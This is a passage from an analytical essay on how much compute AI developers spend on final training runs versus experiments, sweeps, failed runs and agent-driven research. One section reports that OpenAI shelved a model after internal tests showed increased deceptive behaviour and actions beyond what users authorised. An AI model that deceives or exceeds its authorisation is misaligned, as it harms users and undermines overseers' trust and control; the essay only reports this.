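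The other shares in the first table have the same gap. The 82.2% for Olmo 3, for example, leaves out the trials used to choose the hyperparameters that the model inherited.

### Earlier estimates were lower

Researchers began trying to count more than the final run before the big language models appeared. López-Rauhut and colleagues say Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) were arguably the first to measure the cost of researching and developing a new language-processing model. The 2019 paper compared the cost of training the model once with the cost of tuning it and the cost of the whole project. Emma Strubell later co-wrote both audits of the Olmo family.

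The first figures for a large language model come from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights from 2022. Its final run took 31% of the project's compute according to López-Rauhut and colleagues, and 37% of its energy according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Both cite the same carbon audit, so the figures may differ only because one measures compute and the other energy. López-Rauhut and colleagues add that the 31% covers only work on the cluster that ran the final training. For OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, Meta's team put the total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than that of the largest run.

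Cottier and colleagues needed a general rule for estimating the full cost of models such as GPT-4, whose developers had not published how they split their compute between experiments and the final run. They started with GPT-3, whose smaller versions used about 14% as much compute as the main run, but said this almost certainly understated the extra work. They gave more weight to BLOOM, OPT-175B and an estimate that Meta used about half as much capacity for experiments as for training. From these they judged that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run accounts for about 45% of the total. They present the upper end as a guess about how many large experiments might be necessary.

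Every share in the first table falls outside that range. MiniMax's final runs used 22.6% of its compute, so its total compute was 4.4 times that of the final runs. The ratio is 5.6 for Olmo 3, 8 for Z.ai, 10 for OpenAI and more than 25 for Moshi.

The most useful comparison is between two audits by overlapping teams, one of the earlier OLMo models and one of Olmo 3. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) measured the earlier models, which had up to 13 billion weights. Later papers disagree about the development share it found. The Olmo 3 audit gives that share as about half of total compute, while López-Rauhut and colleagues put final training at two thirds of the impact, which leaves a third for development.

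The 2025 paper supports the second reading. Its abstract gives the impact of development as about 50% "of that of training", which makes development a third of the total. In the paper's tables, development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development took 33% of the energy. It also took 41% of the chip time, or 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours. Six of the thirteen final runs were internal models that the institute never released. Counting those as development raises its share of the energy to about 40%.

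Between the two audits, development's share of GPU-hours rose from 41% to 82%, a larger increase than Morrison and colleagues (2026) describe.

They attribute the rise to the number of stages. Training that consists mainly of pre-training has one long cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six, each with its own settings and data to choose. This explains only part of the rise, because the development share in Olmo 3's pre-training stage alone was already 68.5%, compared with 41% for the whole of the earlier project. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the two projects spread their work. The 2025 audit covers several successive OLMo models, seven of them released, and experiments for one could serve the next. Olmo 3 had only two large pre-training runs over which to spread its experiments.

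For the company figures, Epoch AI divides by everything a company spent on research and development in a year, including projects that led nowhere, whereas Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind one model. This broader total would give a lower final-run share even if the companies worked exactly as the BLOOM and OPT-175B teams did.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Denain and Wu hoped that more stock-market listings would bring better data, and named OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic as the likely sources. Anthropic's prospectus became public in October 2026 as an S-1, the form American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public.

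*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. In the first half of 2025, the same remainder was about 52% of a much smaller total.

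An older estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports, is compatible with this. It put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving users. The prospectus gives $2.33 billion for the first half of that year, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second half. That is about twice the first-half figure and about half the $8.95 billion that followed.

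The prospectus does not separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the chips between training, research and serving. As an illustration, if final runs took the same 9.6% to 22.6% share as at the other three companies, Anthropic would have spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on them in those six months. The published figures give no reason to prefer either end of that range.

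Later filings may not reveal much about the split between experiments and final runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the next amendment to add third-quarter results and a share price, neither of which would show it. OpenAI has filed confidentially, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

### What else is in the development share

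Several parts of the development share supply few selection bits or none.

Synthetic data is the largest item that anyone has measured separately, at about a sixth of the energy used to develop Olmo 3. The team used part of that computing to remove practice problems that the model already solved too often to learn from. Most of the rest produced text for the later training stages.

A company may also train a model in full and never release it, either dropping it or selling it privately to a few customers. Denain and Wu left privately sold models out of their final-run costs, though they doubt that this changed the results much. An abandoned model can be a real test of a recipe, but even an expensive run may settle only one question.

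Evaluation uses compute during both experiments and final runs. In the Moshi project, checks on held-out data and tests of partly trained models took 10% of the compute. Generating samples for people to judge took about a quarter of the testing compute. A team needs these checks to compare runs, so it makes sense to count them as part of the search.

Failed and faulty runs are harder to classify, because a run that diverges when the learning rate is too high rules out a setting, while a crash caused by a typing error rules out nothing about the recipe. These runs took 10% of Moshi's compute. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that they made up 42% of all the runs and resulted from bugs, mistaken configurations or poor combinations of settings.

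Companies also use computing to run their own models for internal work. Anthropic's staff, for example, use Claude for coding and other work, and Tom's Hardware counts that computing with research and development. This use supports the search if the models help to write the next recipe, but it differs from training a candidate and measuring the result. The amount of computing it takes is unknown.

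Finally, a company pays for idle chips. Anthropic records the expense as computing becomes available to it, so unused capacity costs the same as capacity in use. Chips can also be idle during a running job. In the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about three quarters of the time while the other GPUs generated answers.

Moshi is the only project with a full breakdown of computing by purpose. Design and tuning took 71% of the total, or about three quarters of everything outside the final runs. That figure is an upper limit on useful testing, because it includes exploration of ideas that Kyutai later discarded for reasons not recorded in the logs. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for a frontier laboratory.

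### Money, GPU-hours and operations

The first table mixes dollars and GPU-hours, and neither directly measures the number of operations. The difference comes mostly from utilization. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging and crashes, while engineers take great care to keep the chips busy in a final run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Denain and Wu conclude that experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

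The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let $s$ be the final runs' share of the money, $u_f$ the utilization in final runs and $u_d$ the utilization in everything else. If every GPU-hour costs the same, then

$$\text{final runs' share of operations} = \frac{s\,u_f}{s\,u_f + (1-s)\,u_d}.$$

As an invented example, suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and operate at 30% of peak, while everything else operates at 15%. The final runs then perform 18% of the operations, nearly twice their share of spending.

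By the formula, experiments that use their chips less fully do fewer operations for the same money, so the final runs' share is larger in operations than in dollars. Morrison and colleagues get this backwards in the Olmo 3 audit, where they write that low utilization in research would make the gap between development and final runs even larger in operations than in dollars or GPU-hours.

Measurements for Olmo 3 suggest that the correction is small. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so a chip doing development work drew about 8% less power than one in a final run. The difference was larger in the 2025 audit, where development took 41% of the hours but only 33% of the energy. However, one of the models in that audit had trained on a different supercomputer, and the two totals may not cover the same runs. Power is only a rough guide to operations, because a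 chip can draw a lot of power while doing little useful arithmetic.

Pricing methods also differ. Cottier and colleagues found that pricing a final run at cloud rental rates gave a figure about twice as high, on average, as calculating its cost from the hardware's purchase price and energy use. Epoch AI prices final runs at rental rates, which suits OpenAI in 2024 and MiniMax because both rented their chips. Z.ai owns some of its hardware, but its reported total covers only fees to outside suppliers. Because that total leaves out the cost of its own chips, its 12.3% share may be too high.

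Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning has much lower utilization than pre-training, even in a final run. As companies put more of a final run's budget into reinforcement learning, $u_f$ therefore falls towards $u_d$, and the share of operations moves back towards the share of money. If the low range in their appendix is right, a final run that is mostly reinforcement learning could use its chips less fully than the experiments that led to it.

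## How many full-scale runs and finished candidates does one model take?

A frontier model probably takes one complete, full-size pre-training run, several large derisking runs that fall short of that, and between a few and a few dozen finished candidates that differ in their post-training. No company has published these counts, so this is a judgement based on remarks by staff, the records of one open project, and spending figures, which set an upper limit.

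### The ceiling

Suppose a company spends an amount $C$ on research and development compute, and $F$ of it goes to final runs, so that the final-run share is $s = F/C$. If the company had spent everything on runs as expensive as the final ones, it could have made

$$\frac{C}{F} = \frac{1}{s}$$

of them, including the final run itself. A share of 10% allows at most ten full-scale runs, nine of them trials. Money is a better unit here than operations, because a full-size trial would keep its chips about as busy as a final run does.

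| Developer or model | Final-run share | Most full-scale runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10 (8 to 12.5, depending on how OpenAI spreads research costs over the years) |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4 (8 without its video models) |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8 |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 6 |
| Moshi | under 4% | over 25 |

The ceilings for the three companies are estimates, and those for Olmo 3 and Moshi come from measured GPU time.

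"One run" in the table means a whole set of final runs. For OpenAI, Epoch AI included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo, five reasoning models and a group of GPT-4o updates. A ceiling of ten means that OpenAI could have paid for that set ten times. The ceiling is much higher for a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between $10^{25}$ and $5\times10^{25}$ operations. A run in the middle of that range costs about $50 million if the chips work at a quarter of their peak rate and rent for $2 an hour, so $5 billion would have bought about a hundred GPT-4o runs.

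The number of full-scale runs is far below the ceiling, because most development compute goes to other things, including small experiments, synthetic data, evaluation and idle chips. The Olmo 3 team used about 2.8 million GPU-hours on experiments in the pre-training stage. That was enough for nearly three more pre-training runs of the 32-billion-weight model, but Ettinger and colleagues describe only one. They developed the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger size.

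A company with enough computing for two full-size runs has a reason to do one run of twice the size instead. *GPT 4.5*, which partly transcribes a conversation about the model, quotes a member of OpenAI's team saying that the loss on unseen text "scales predictably" with size. As long as that holds, more computing in one run brings a fairly reliable gain, while a second run of the same size might only confirm what the team already expected.

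### GPT-4.5

The estimate of roughly $390 million for GPT-4.5 uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumed ranges, about 63,200 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 per GPU-hour, or about 185 million GPU-hours in total. OpenAI's whole 2024 budget of about $5 billion would have paid for nearly 13 such runs. To finish them within a year, OpenAI would have needed more than four sets of 63,000 chips in constant use.

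OpenAI had trouble assembling even one set of chips. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, says in the transcript on *GPT 4.5* that the computing was "not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's chip count, which rests largely on one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. If other sites took part, the run may have used more chips and cost more. Either way, a full-size rehearsal would have occupied the chips needed for the final run.

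OpenAI's team hasn't said how many large derisking runs it did or how large they were. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the same conversation, describes about two years of planning and derisking. If that is right, part of the preparation came out of an earlier year's budget, and the ceiling for 2024 doesn't cover it.

Derisking runs can be a small part of the whole budget. For example, a run with a tenth of GPT-4.5's computing would have cost about $39 million. Ten such runs would have cost as much as the final run, but less than 8% of what OpenAI spent on research and development that year.

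Even after the derisking runs, the team was still fixing faults once the final run had started, and one member recalled a big improvement in performance after they resolved a few of them. The expected finishing date kept moving, from around two years away to "something tangible". One fault crashed the program only once every hundred or thousand steps, which would be easy to miss in a short trial. Worrying signs were also poor evidence that a run would fail. When someone asked how often a run looked really bad and then turned out fine, the answer was "probably about half the time".

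### Restarts

Teams often interrupt a large training run and restart it, so the number of starts is a poor guide to the number of complete runs. In the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen said that people often stop runs of large models, analyse them and start them again, and that OpenAI had done so with GPT-4 and the o-series.

The best-known public record of such a run is the logbook that Meta's researchers kept for OPT-175B, their 2022 attempt to reproduce GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months, partly because of hardware failures. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. All of this counts as one run under the convention that a restart from saved weights is not a new run. But the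 team lowered the learning rate in response to a result, so a final run can contain a little of the research loop.

Olmo 3 is a milder example. The team started training the 7-billion-weight model on a learning-rate schedule meant for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half so that the run would cover 5.93 trillion. It planned to train the 32-billion-weight model on 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion.

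The larger run lost about a fifth of its GPU time to crashes, restarts and slower periods. Ettinger and colleagues report 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens need about 780,000 GPU-hours, but the run occupied its chips for about 977,000. The reported speed may be a best case, which would make the true loss smaller.

### How many runs fit in a year

Time limits the number of full-scale runs more tightly than money does. At about four months each, three runs like GPT-4.5's would fit into a year one after another. But Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. After two years of growth at that rate, a run like GPT-4.5's would take about eight months, and only one or two would fit into a year.

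Epoch AI expects the lengthening to stop at around nine months. The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3 times a year and computing per dollar about 1.35 times, which makes 4.05 times together. Suppose a run must finish at a date $D$ and takes $T$ years, and the developer fixes the chips and algorithms at the start. The effective computing in the run is then proportional to

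$$T \times 4.05^{\,D-T}.$$

A longer run has more time to compute but starts with worse tools. The product of run time and starting tool quality is largest at $T = 1/\ln 4.05$, or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months. The inputs are uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The calculation also leaves out some of developers' options, such as adding new chips partway through a run.

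The same reasoning weighs against a full-length rehearsal. In 8.6 months, progress at this rate multiplies the effective computing that a dollar buys by about 2.7, so by the time the rehearsal finished, the team could already improve the recipe it was about to repeat. It would also have a complete model, which it would probably rather sell than treat as a test.

OpenAI released a new base model every 11 to 16 months on average. If a training run takes four months, that leaves time for at most two or three full-length rehearsals per base model. If a run takes eight months, it leaves time for at most one. A company could fit in more rehearsals only if it had enough chips for several full-size runs at once.

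### From one base to many candidates

Once a base model exists, making further full-size models from it takes little compute. The table follows the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 through training. Each GPU-hour figure is the number of chips multiplied by the time, both as reported by Ettinger and colleagues, so some figures include a little evaluation.

| Stage | Runs | Chips and time | GPU-hours |
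|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 | 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 | 977,000 |
| Mid-training | 2 side by side, then merged | 512 GPUs each, about 1.5 days | 37,000 |
| Extension to longer documents | 1 | 1,024 GPUs, about a day | 25,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4, one per learning rate | 256 GPUs each, 36 hours | 37,000 |
| Preference tuning | 1 sweep, number of runs not given | 64 GPUs per run, about 18 hours | 1,200 per run |
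| Reinforcement learning, first release | More than 1, number not given | About 5 days | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning, continued | 1 | 224 GPUs for 21 days | 113,000 |

The team pre-trained once at each size and then repeated the later stages. It ran four versions of supervised fine-tuning for less than 4% of the GPU-hours that pre-training took. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to repeat post-training to find the best settings for each base model, because post-training theory is less developed, especially for reinforcement learning. They hope to reduce this repetition in future work. The models in each sweep are full-size but share the same pre-training, so comparing them only tests choices about the later stages.

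The search can continue after a release, as the last row of the table shows. After publishing Olmo 3 Think, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another three weeks to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The first model was therefore also an intermediate candidate for the second.

Frontier companies probably follow a similar pattern on a larger scale. In estimating OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that making an o-series reasoning model took 1% to 30% of the computing used for its base. The computing for one base would then be enough to make 3 to 100 reasoning models. The range is wide because OpenAI has not said how much computing the models took.

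### Choosing among finished models

A team can choose among checkpoints saved during its runs as well as the final weights of each run. It can also *merge* models by averaging their weights, which works best when the models started from the same earlier weights. Merging lets a team keep something from several runs instead of discarding all but one. In Olmo 3's mid-training, the team merged its two runs and then used evaluations to decide which weights to carry forward. The two runs and their merge make three candidates, and the saved checkpoints add more.

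Choosing candidates by benchmark score partly rewards luck, because every score includes some and the highest scorer has probably had more of it than the others. To check for this bias, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and didn't run Olmo 3 on them until its release. The 32-billion-weight base model was level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the mathematics tests used during development (61.9 against 62.0) but about 11 points behind on the reserved mathematics test. In coding, its lead of about 3 points grew to 10 on the reserved test. The reserved tests contain different kinds of questions, which seems to affect these results more than any bias from selection.

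Companies can also use public votes to choose among candidates. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. Companies could publish the score of a variant they liked and withhold the rest. Pre-training 27 large models would have been extremely expensive, so the variants were probably post-trained versions of a few base models.

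The gain from choosing among 27 variants depends on how much they really differ. If they were all equally good, and their scores had independent random errors with the same spread, the best score would lie, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. The company could advertise a higher score, but the model would be no better. The choice can supply at most 4.8 bits of selection, all of which would be noise in this example.

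### Models that never came out

Some candidates are dropped after a launch has been planned. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The GPT-6.1 release counted earlier did not include this model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes acted beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that it also wrote better and gave up less easily on difficult work. OpenAI therefore rejected a candidate that was ahead on some measures, and a count based on capability scores alone would miss this.

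OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base, so the most expensive part of the cancelled work may still be used. Its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and only recently resumed. Fifty days, including a pause, is too short for a new pre-training run on the scale of GPT-4.5's. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore use either an existing base, quite possibly GPT-6.1 Astra's, or one whose training was already well under way.

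Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro seems to have failed for a different reason. Google had promised it for June 2026. In July, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) attributed the delay partly to weak coding performance. On 30 September Google said it no longer planned to release the model and announced Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is larger than the earlier Pro models, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, so it probably had its own pre-training run. Google has not said how many versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro it trained, or whether any began with a new base.

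The cost of cancelled models counts as development spending, so some of the trial runs that OpenAI's 2024 budget could have paid for, at most about nine, may have been complete models that nobody outside the company ever used.

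## How many small experiments and sweeps are run?

Most of the runs behind a model are small, and there can be thousands of them. Two research projects kept logs complete enough to count their runs. One ran about 3,500 training jobs in nine months, and the other ran about 4,800 in six. Both built models far smaller than a frontier one. Counts of how many tested changes were kept are much rarer. The clearest come from AI agents experimenting on tiny models. These agents kept about 3% to 10% of the changes they tried.

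### The Moshi log

Kyutai logged 3,534 runs for Moshi over nine months, or about 13 a day. The log covers the main model, the sound module and the speech generator, but not the ordinary language model inside Moshi. López-Rauhut and colleagues sorted the runs into eight groups by GPU time, which the table merges into four. The group counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages, except for the count of the 19 largest runs.

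| Size of run | Runs | Share of runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one GPU-day | about 1,480 | 42% | very little |
| One GPU-day to one GPU-month | about 1,590 | 45% | about 11%, with the row above |
| One GPU-month to three GPU-years | about 440 | 12.5% | about 59% |
| Over three GPU-years | 19 | 0.5% | 30% |

A GPU-month is about 730 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs for nearly four days. The average run was close to that size, but few individual runs were. The 87% of runs that used less than one GPU-month averaged about four GPU-days each, while the 19 largest averaged about five GPU-years, more than 400 times as much.

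This is the pattern to expect from a team that tests many ideas using little compute and commits to a few. In the early months Kyutai ran many short jobs on few GPUs, trying out different architectures and ways for the model to operate. After settling on a general design, it pre-trained the main model in fewer and much longer runs. Only the pre-training stage had runs above five GPU-years, and they took 43% of that stage's compute. No fine-tuning run of the main model used more than one GPU-month. The log contains six final runs, one for each training phase of the three modules, so about one run in 590 produced weights that Kyutai released.

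However, the size of a run also depends on what it trains. Many of the smallest runs were for debugging, fine-tuning or the sound module, which need little compute even in their final form. A small run in the log may therefore be a final run rather than a first test of a larger one.

Of the runs, 1,472 (42%) failed. The team stopped most of these quickly, and only four exceeded one GPU-year. Counting only complete executions as training runs would exclude most of the failures and lower the total towards 2,062. Some of the failures did test the recipe, but the log groups them with coding mistakes, so the number of real tests among them is unknown.

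The 80 ablation runs were much larger on average, and thirteen of them used more than a GPU-year each. Most of the ablations came too late to influence Moshi's design. Subtracting the failures and the ablations leaves 1,982 runs, including debugging runs that tested code rather than ideas.

### A smaller model with more runs

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) reports the number of training jobs behind LISA, a 2018 model that labels the parts of speech in a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. The project lasted 172 days and included 123 small grid searches. A grid search is a sweep that trains a model at every combination of a few chosen hyperparameter values, so a search over three learning rates, four network widths and three batch sizes would take 36 jobs. The LISA searches came to 4,789 jobs, an average of 39 per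 search.

The jobs lasted from three minutes, which indicated a crash, to nine days, with an average of about two days. Together they used 9,998 GPU-days, enough to keep about 60 GPUs busy for the whole project. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, so the project used about 2,000 times as much. Strubell and colleagues estimate that tuning the finished design for a new dataset takes 24 jobs, so the whole project used as much GPU time as tuning the model for about 83 new datasets.

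LISA had over a thousand more runs than Moshi but used less than a tenth of the GPU time, on older and slower chips. A project can have a high run count because its model takes little compute to train.

Some of LISA's jobs may also have been avoidable. Strubell and colleagues recommend replacing exhaustive grid search with random search or with Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. They note that language researchers rarely used either method, probably because the tools did not fit well with the usual training software.

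### How open language-model teams limit their tests

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* also warns against large grids. It advises teams to start from an existing design that works and test one promising change at a time. A change that helps becomes part of the baseline for the next test. A change can also qualify by making the model faster, smaller or more stable, provided it does not harm quality too much.

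Ten changes that can each be on or off have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, but testing them one after another takes only 11 runs, including the baseline. The team can then remove each change from the finished recipe in turn to see whether it still helps, which takes up to ten more runs. However, a team that tests changes one at a time can miss those that work only in combination.

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that most ablations for SmolLM3 used a model with 1 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to weights times tokens, each of these used about 1/730 as much compute as the final run. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, another summary of the playbook, gives a total of more than 160,000 GPU-hours for ablations and debugging, over half as much compute as the final run. Half the compute of the final run would be enough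 for about 370 ablations of that size. The actual number was probably lower, because the same hours also covered debugging and tests on larger models.

The appendix to Morrison and colleagues' audit doesn't give the number of experiments for Olmo 3, so the only way to get a figure is by the same kind of arithmetic. Dividing the development hours by the hours one final run took gives the number of full-length runs that would have fit in that time. Where the ordinary and reasoning versions differ, the table uses the reasoning version.

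| Stage | Development GPU-hours | Equivalent runs at 7 billion weights | Equivalent runs at 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,790,000 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,419,000 | 499 | 166 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 278,000 | 116 | 31 |
| Preference tuning | 65,000 | 228 | 99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297,000 | 133 | 14 |
| All stages | 6,850,000 | about 990 | about 310 |

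The actual number of experiments was probably well above 990, because many tests are much smaller than a final run. If the average Olmo 3 experiment had been as large as the average Moshi run, about 800 GPU-hours, there would have been about 8,600 experiments. That figure is only an illustration, because the audit doesn't give the average size.

Ettinger and colleagues describe how the Olmo team chose its mid-training data in two stages, which suggests how experiment sizes varied. People first ran many light experiments in parallel, each to find data that would improve a particular ability. The team then combined the promising data into candidate mixtures and tested each mixture as a whole, including how well the model did after supervised fine-tuning.

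Some of the earlier Olmo tests were larger. To find out whether merging models helps, the OLMo 2 team continued training its pre-trained model, which has 7 billion weights, on six data mixtures. It ran each mixture three times with the data in a different order, and each run covered 50 billion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that averaging the three sets of weights always matched or beat the best single run. The team used 18 runs to settle this one question about the recipe, and the Olmo 3 team kept merging models.

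Tests of data mixtures can also be tiny. *Olmix* (2026) describes a search that uses proxy runs of 30 million weights, each on one GPU, to choose the mixture for a model of 1 billion weights that needs 32 GPUs. The number of proxy runs $K$ depends on the number of data types $m$ in the mixture:

$$K \approx c\,(m+1), \qquad c = 1, 2 \text{ or } 3.$$

Choosing a mixture of 12 types of data, such as code, encyclopedias and scientific papers, would take between 13 and 39 runs. Trying every combination of three possible amounts of each type would take $3^{12}$, or 531,441. A team can repeat the smaller search whenever it gets new data, so the runs may add up over a project.

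### Studies that train hundreds of models

Some experiments measure a general relationship instead of choosing a setting for a particular model. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) used 472 runs to study how the mixture of training data affects models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion weights. Each run used a mixture chosen uniformly at random and copied its other settings from the OLMo project.

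The smallest size had the most runs, 115, and the largest had 68. Assuming compute is proportional to weights times tokens, those 68 runs took about 60% of the total compute, though they were only 14% of the runs. All 472 runs together used about 7% as much compute as the final run of SmolLM3.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, made more than 450 runs to find out when it pays to build on an old model instead of starting from scratch. They trained small base models, some with only 0.1 billion weights, on $D_1$ tokens of web text. They then trained each one on a further $D_2$ tokens, either switching to code or mathematics or making the network larger and staying with web text. For one of the base models they tried five values of each quantity in every combination. They found that the final loss $L$ follows

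$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E .$$

$A$, $E$ and the three $\alpha$'s are positive constants fitted to the results. A larger $D_1$ gives the second stage a better starting model, but it also brings the exponent on $D_2$ closer to zero, so additional tokens help less. This formula fitted better than three alternatives in all eight setups compared on the smallest base model.

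The hundreds of runs thus went into estimating a handful of constants for each setup. The study is useful even if nobody adopts a winning model, because a team can use the formula to decide whether to reuse an old base without testing both options at full size. The study also needed fewer than 450 separate training runs, because Liew and Kato used a steady learning-rate schedule like SmolLM3's, which let them use checkpoints from longer runs to imitate shorter ones.

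### Automated search and AI agents

Programs were choosing experiments long before language models could write code. In *neural architecture search*, a program proposes network designs, trains them and uses the scores to propose more. Strubell and colleagues worked out the cost of a 2019 search by So and colleagues for a better transformer. The search ran 979 million training steps, equal to about 3,260 complete runs of the base model at 300,000 steps each. It may have tried more designs than that, because such searches often stop weak candidates early. The winning design raised the record for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points, to 29.7 on BLEU, which scores a translation by its similarity to human ones. Renting the chips at on-demand prices would have cost about $150,000.

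In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, released *autoresearch*, in which an AI agent runs experiments on a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for up to five minutes and checks the loss on text the model has not seen. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next attempt; otherwise it drops the change.

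Karpathy set the agent to work on nanochat, his small open language-model project, which he had thought was already fairly well tuned by hand. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026), working on a 12-layer version (gu-log, *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?*, 2026). Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer version, which cut the time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is an 11% reduction, or about 0.6% per change if all 20 contributed equally.

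Garry's List gives another tally for Karpathy's agent, which had kept 29 of 276 changes while working on nanochat with eight GPUs. This may have been an early stage of the same search, in which case some of the 29 failed later checks.

Critics of autoresearch argue that most of its changes adjusted familiar settings such as the batch size, and that Bayesian search could have found them in fewer runs. Karpathy answers that an agent can also rewrite the code. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in another project, and it added new components to the network, some of which helped. The time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Both points may be right, since a search can include some new ideas and still spend most of its runs on tuning.

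*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system built at Morgan Stanley. Its agents study the data, write and check their own evaluation code, and then run a campaign of up to 50 experiments. An agent called the Strategist proposes the experiments, and others called Workers carry them out. After each round, the Strategist updates a playbook of lessons that all the agents read.

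In one task, the agents had to design a language model with fewer than 100 million weights and train it in 20 minutes on one GPU. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent, AlphaLab reached 0.970, which is 22% lower than the 1.248 that GPT-5.2 scored in a single attempt. A simple loop like Karpathy's, also limited to 50 attempts, made three improvements and ended at 1.020. The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of system, since AlphaLab reached 0.758 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

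Chance also affected the results. Hogan and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 campaign five times from the same starting point, and the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, with an average of 0.994. The simple loop therefore did as well as AlphaLab's worst campaign. They also ran AlphaLab without the playbook and reported a score of 0.994, which they counted as 2.5% worse. That score equals the average of the five ordinary campaigns, so the test gives no good evidence that the playbook helped. Removing the first stage, in which an agent studies the data, gave 1.091, worse than any of the five. That stage probably does help, though the evidence is a single campaign.

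Agents also waste experiments. With GPT-5.2, 38% of AlphaLab's experiments failed, mainly because the agent's code did not work with the current version of a standard software library. This is close to Moshi's 42%. A smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, ran 33 experiments without a valid result because it could not calculate the score correctly.

### Agents are not experiments

The number of agents is a poor indicator of the number of experiments. Karpathy's 700 experiments came from one agent working in a loop. In AlphaLab, each Worker does only one job, such as writing the code for an experiment, analysing the results or repairing a failure. An experiment that succeeds on the first try takes two of these jobs, and one that needs both permitted repairs takes four. A campaign of 50 experiments could therefore involve 100 to 200 Worker jobs, in addition to the agents that study the data, check the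 evaluation code and watch for errors.

Much of the work AI agents do involves no training, probably including a good deal of Anthropic's internal use of Claude. A company with no spare chips could use ten times as many agents, or have them write most of its code, and still run the same number of training experiments.

### Compute or labour

Whether compute or labour limits the number of trials depends on their size. An AlphaLab campaign spends $150 to $200 on the language model behind its agents, or $3 to $4 per experiment. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20 minutes of training on one GPU costs about 67 cents. For runs this small, the language model costs about five times as much as the training.

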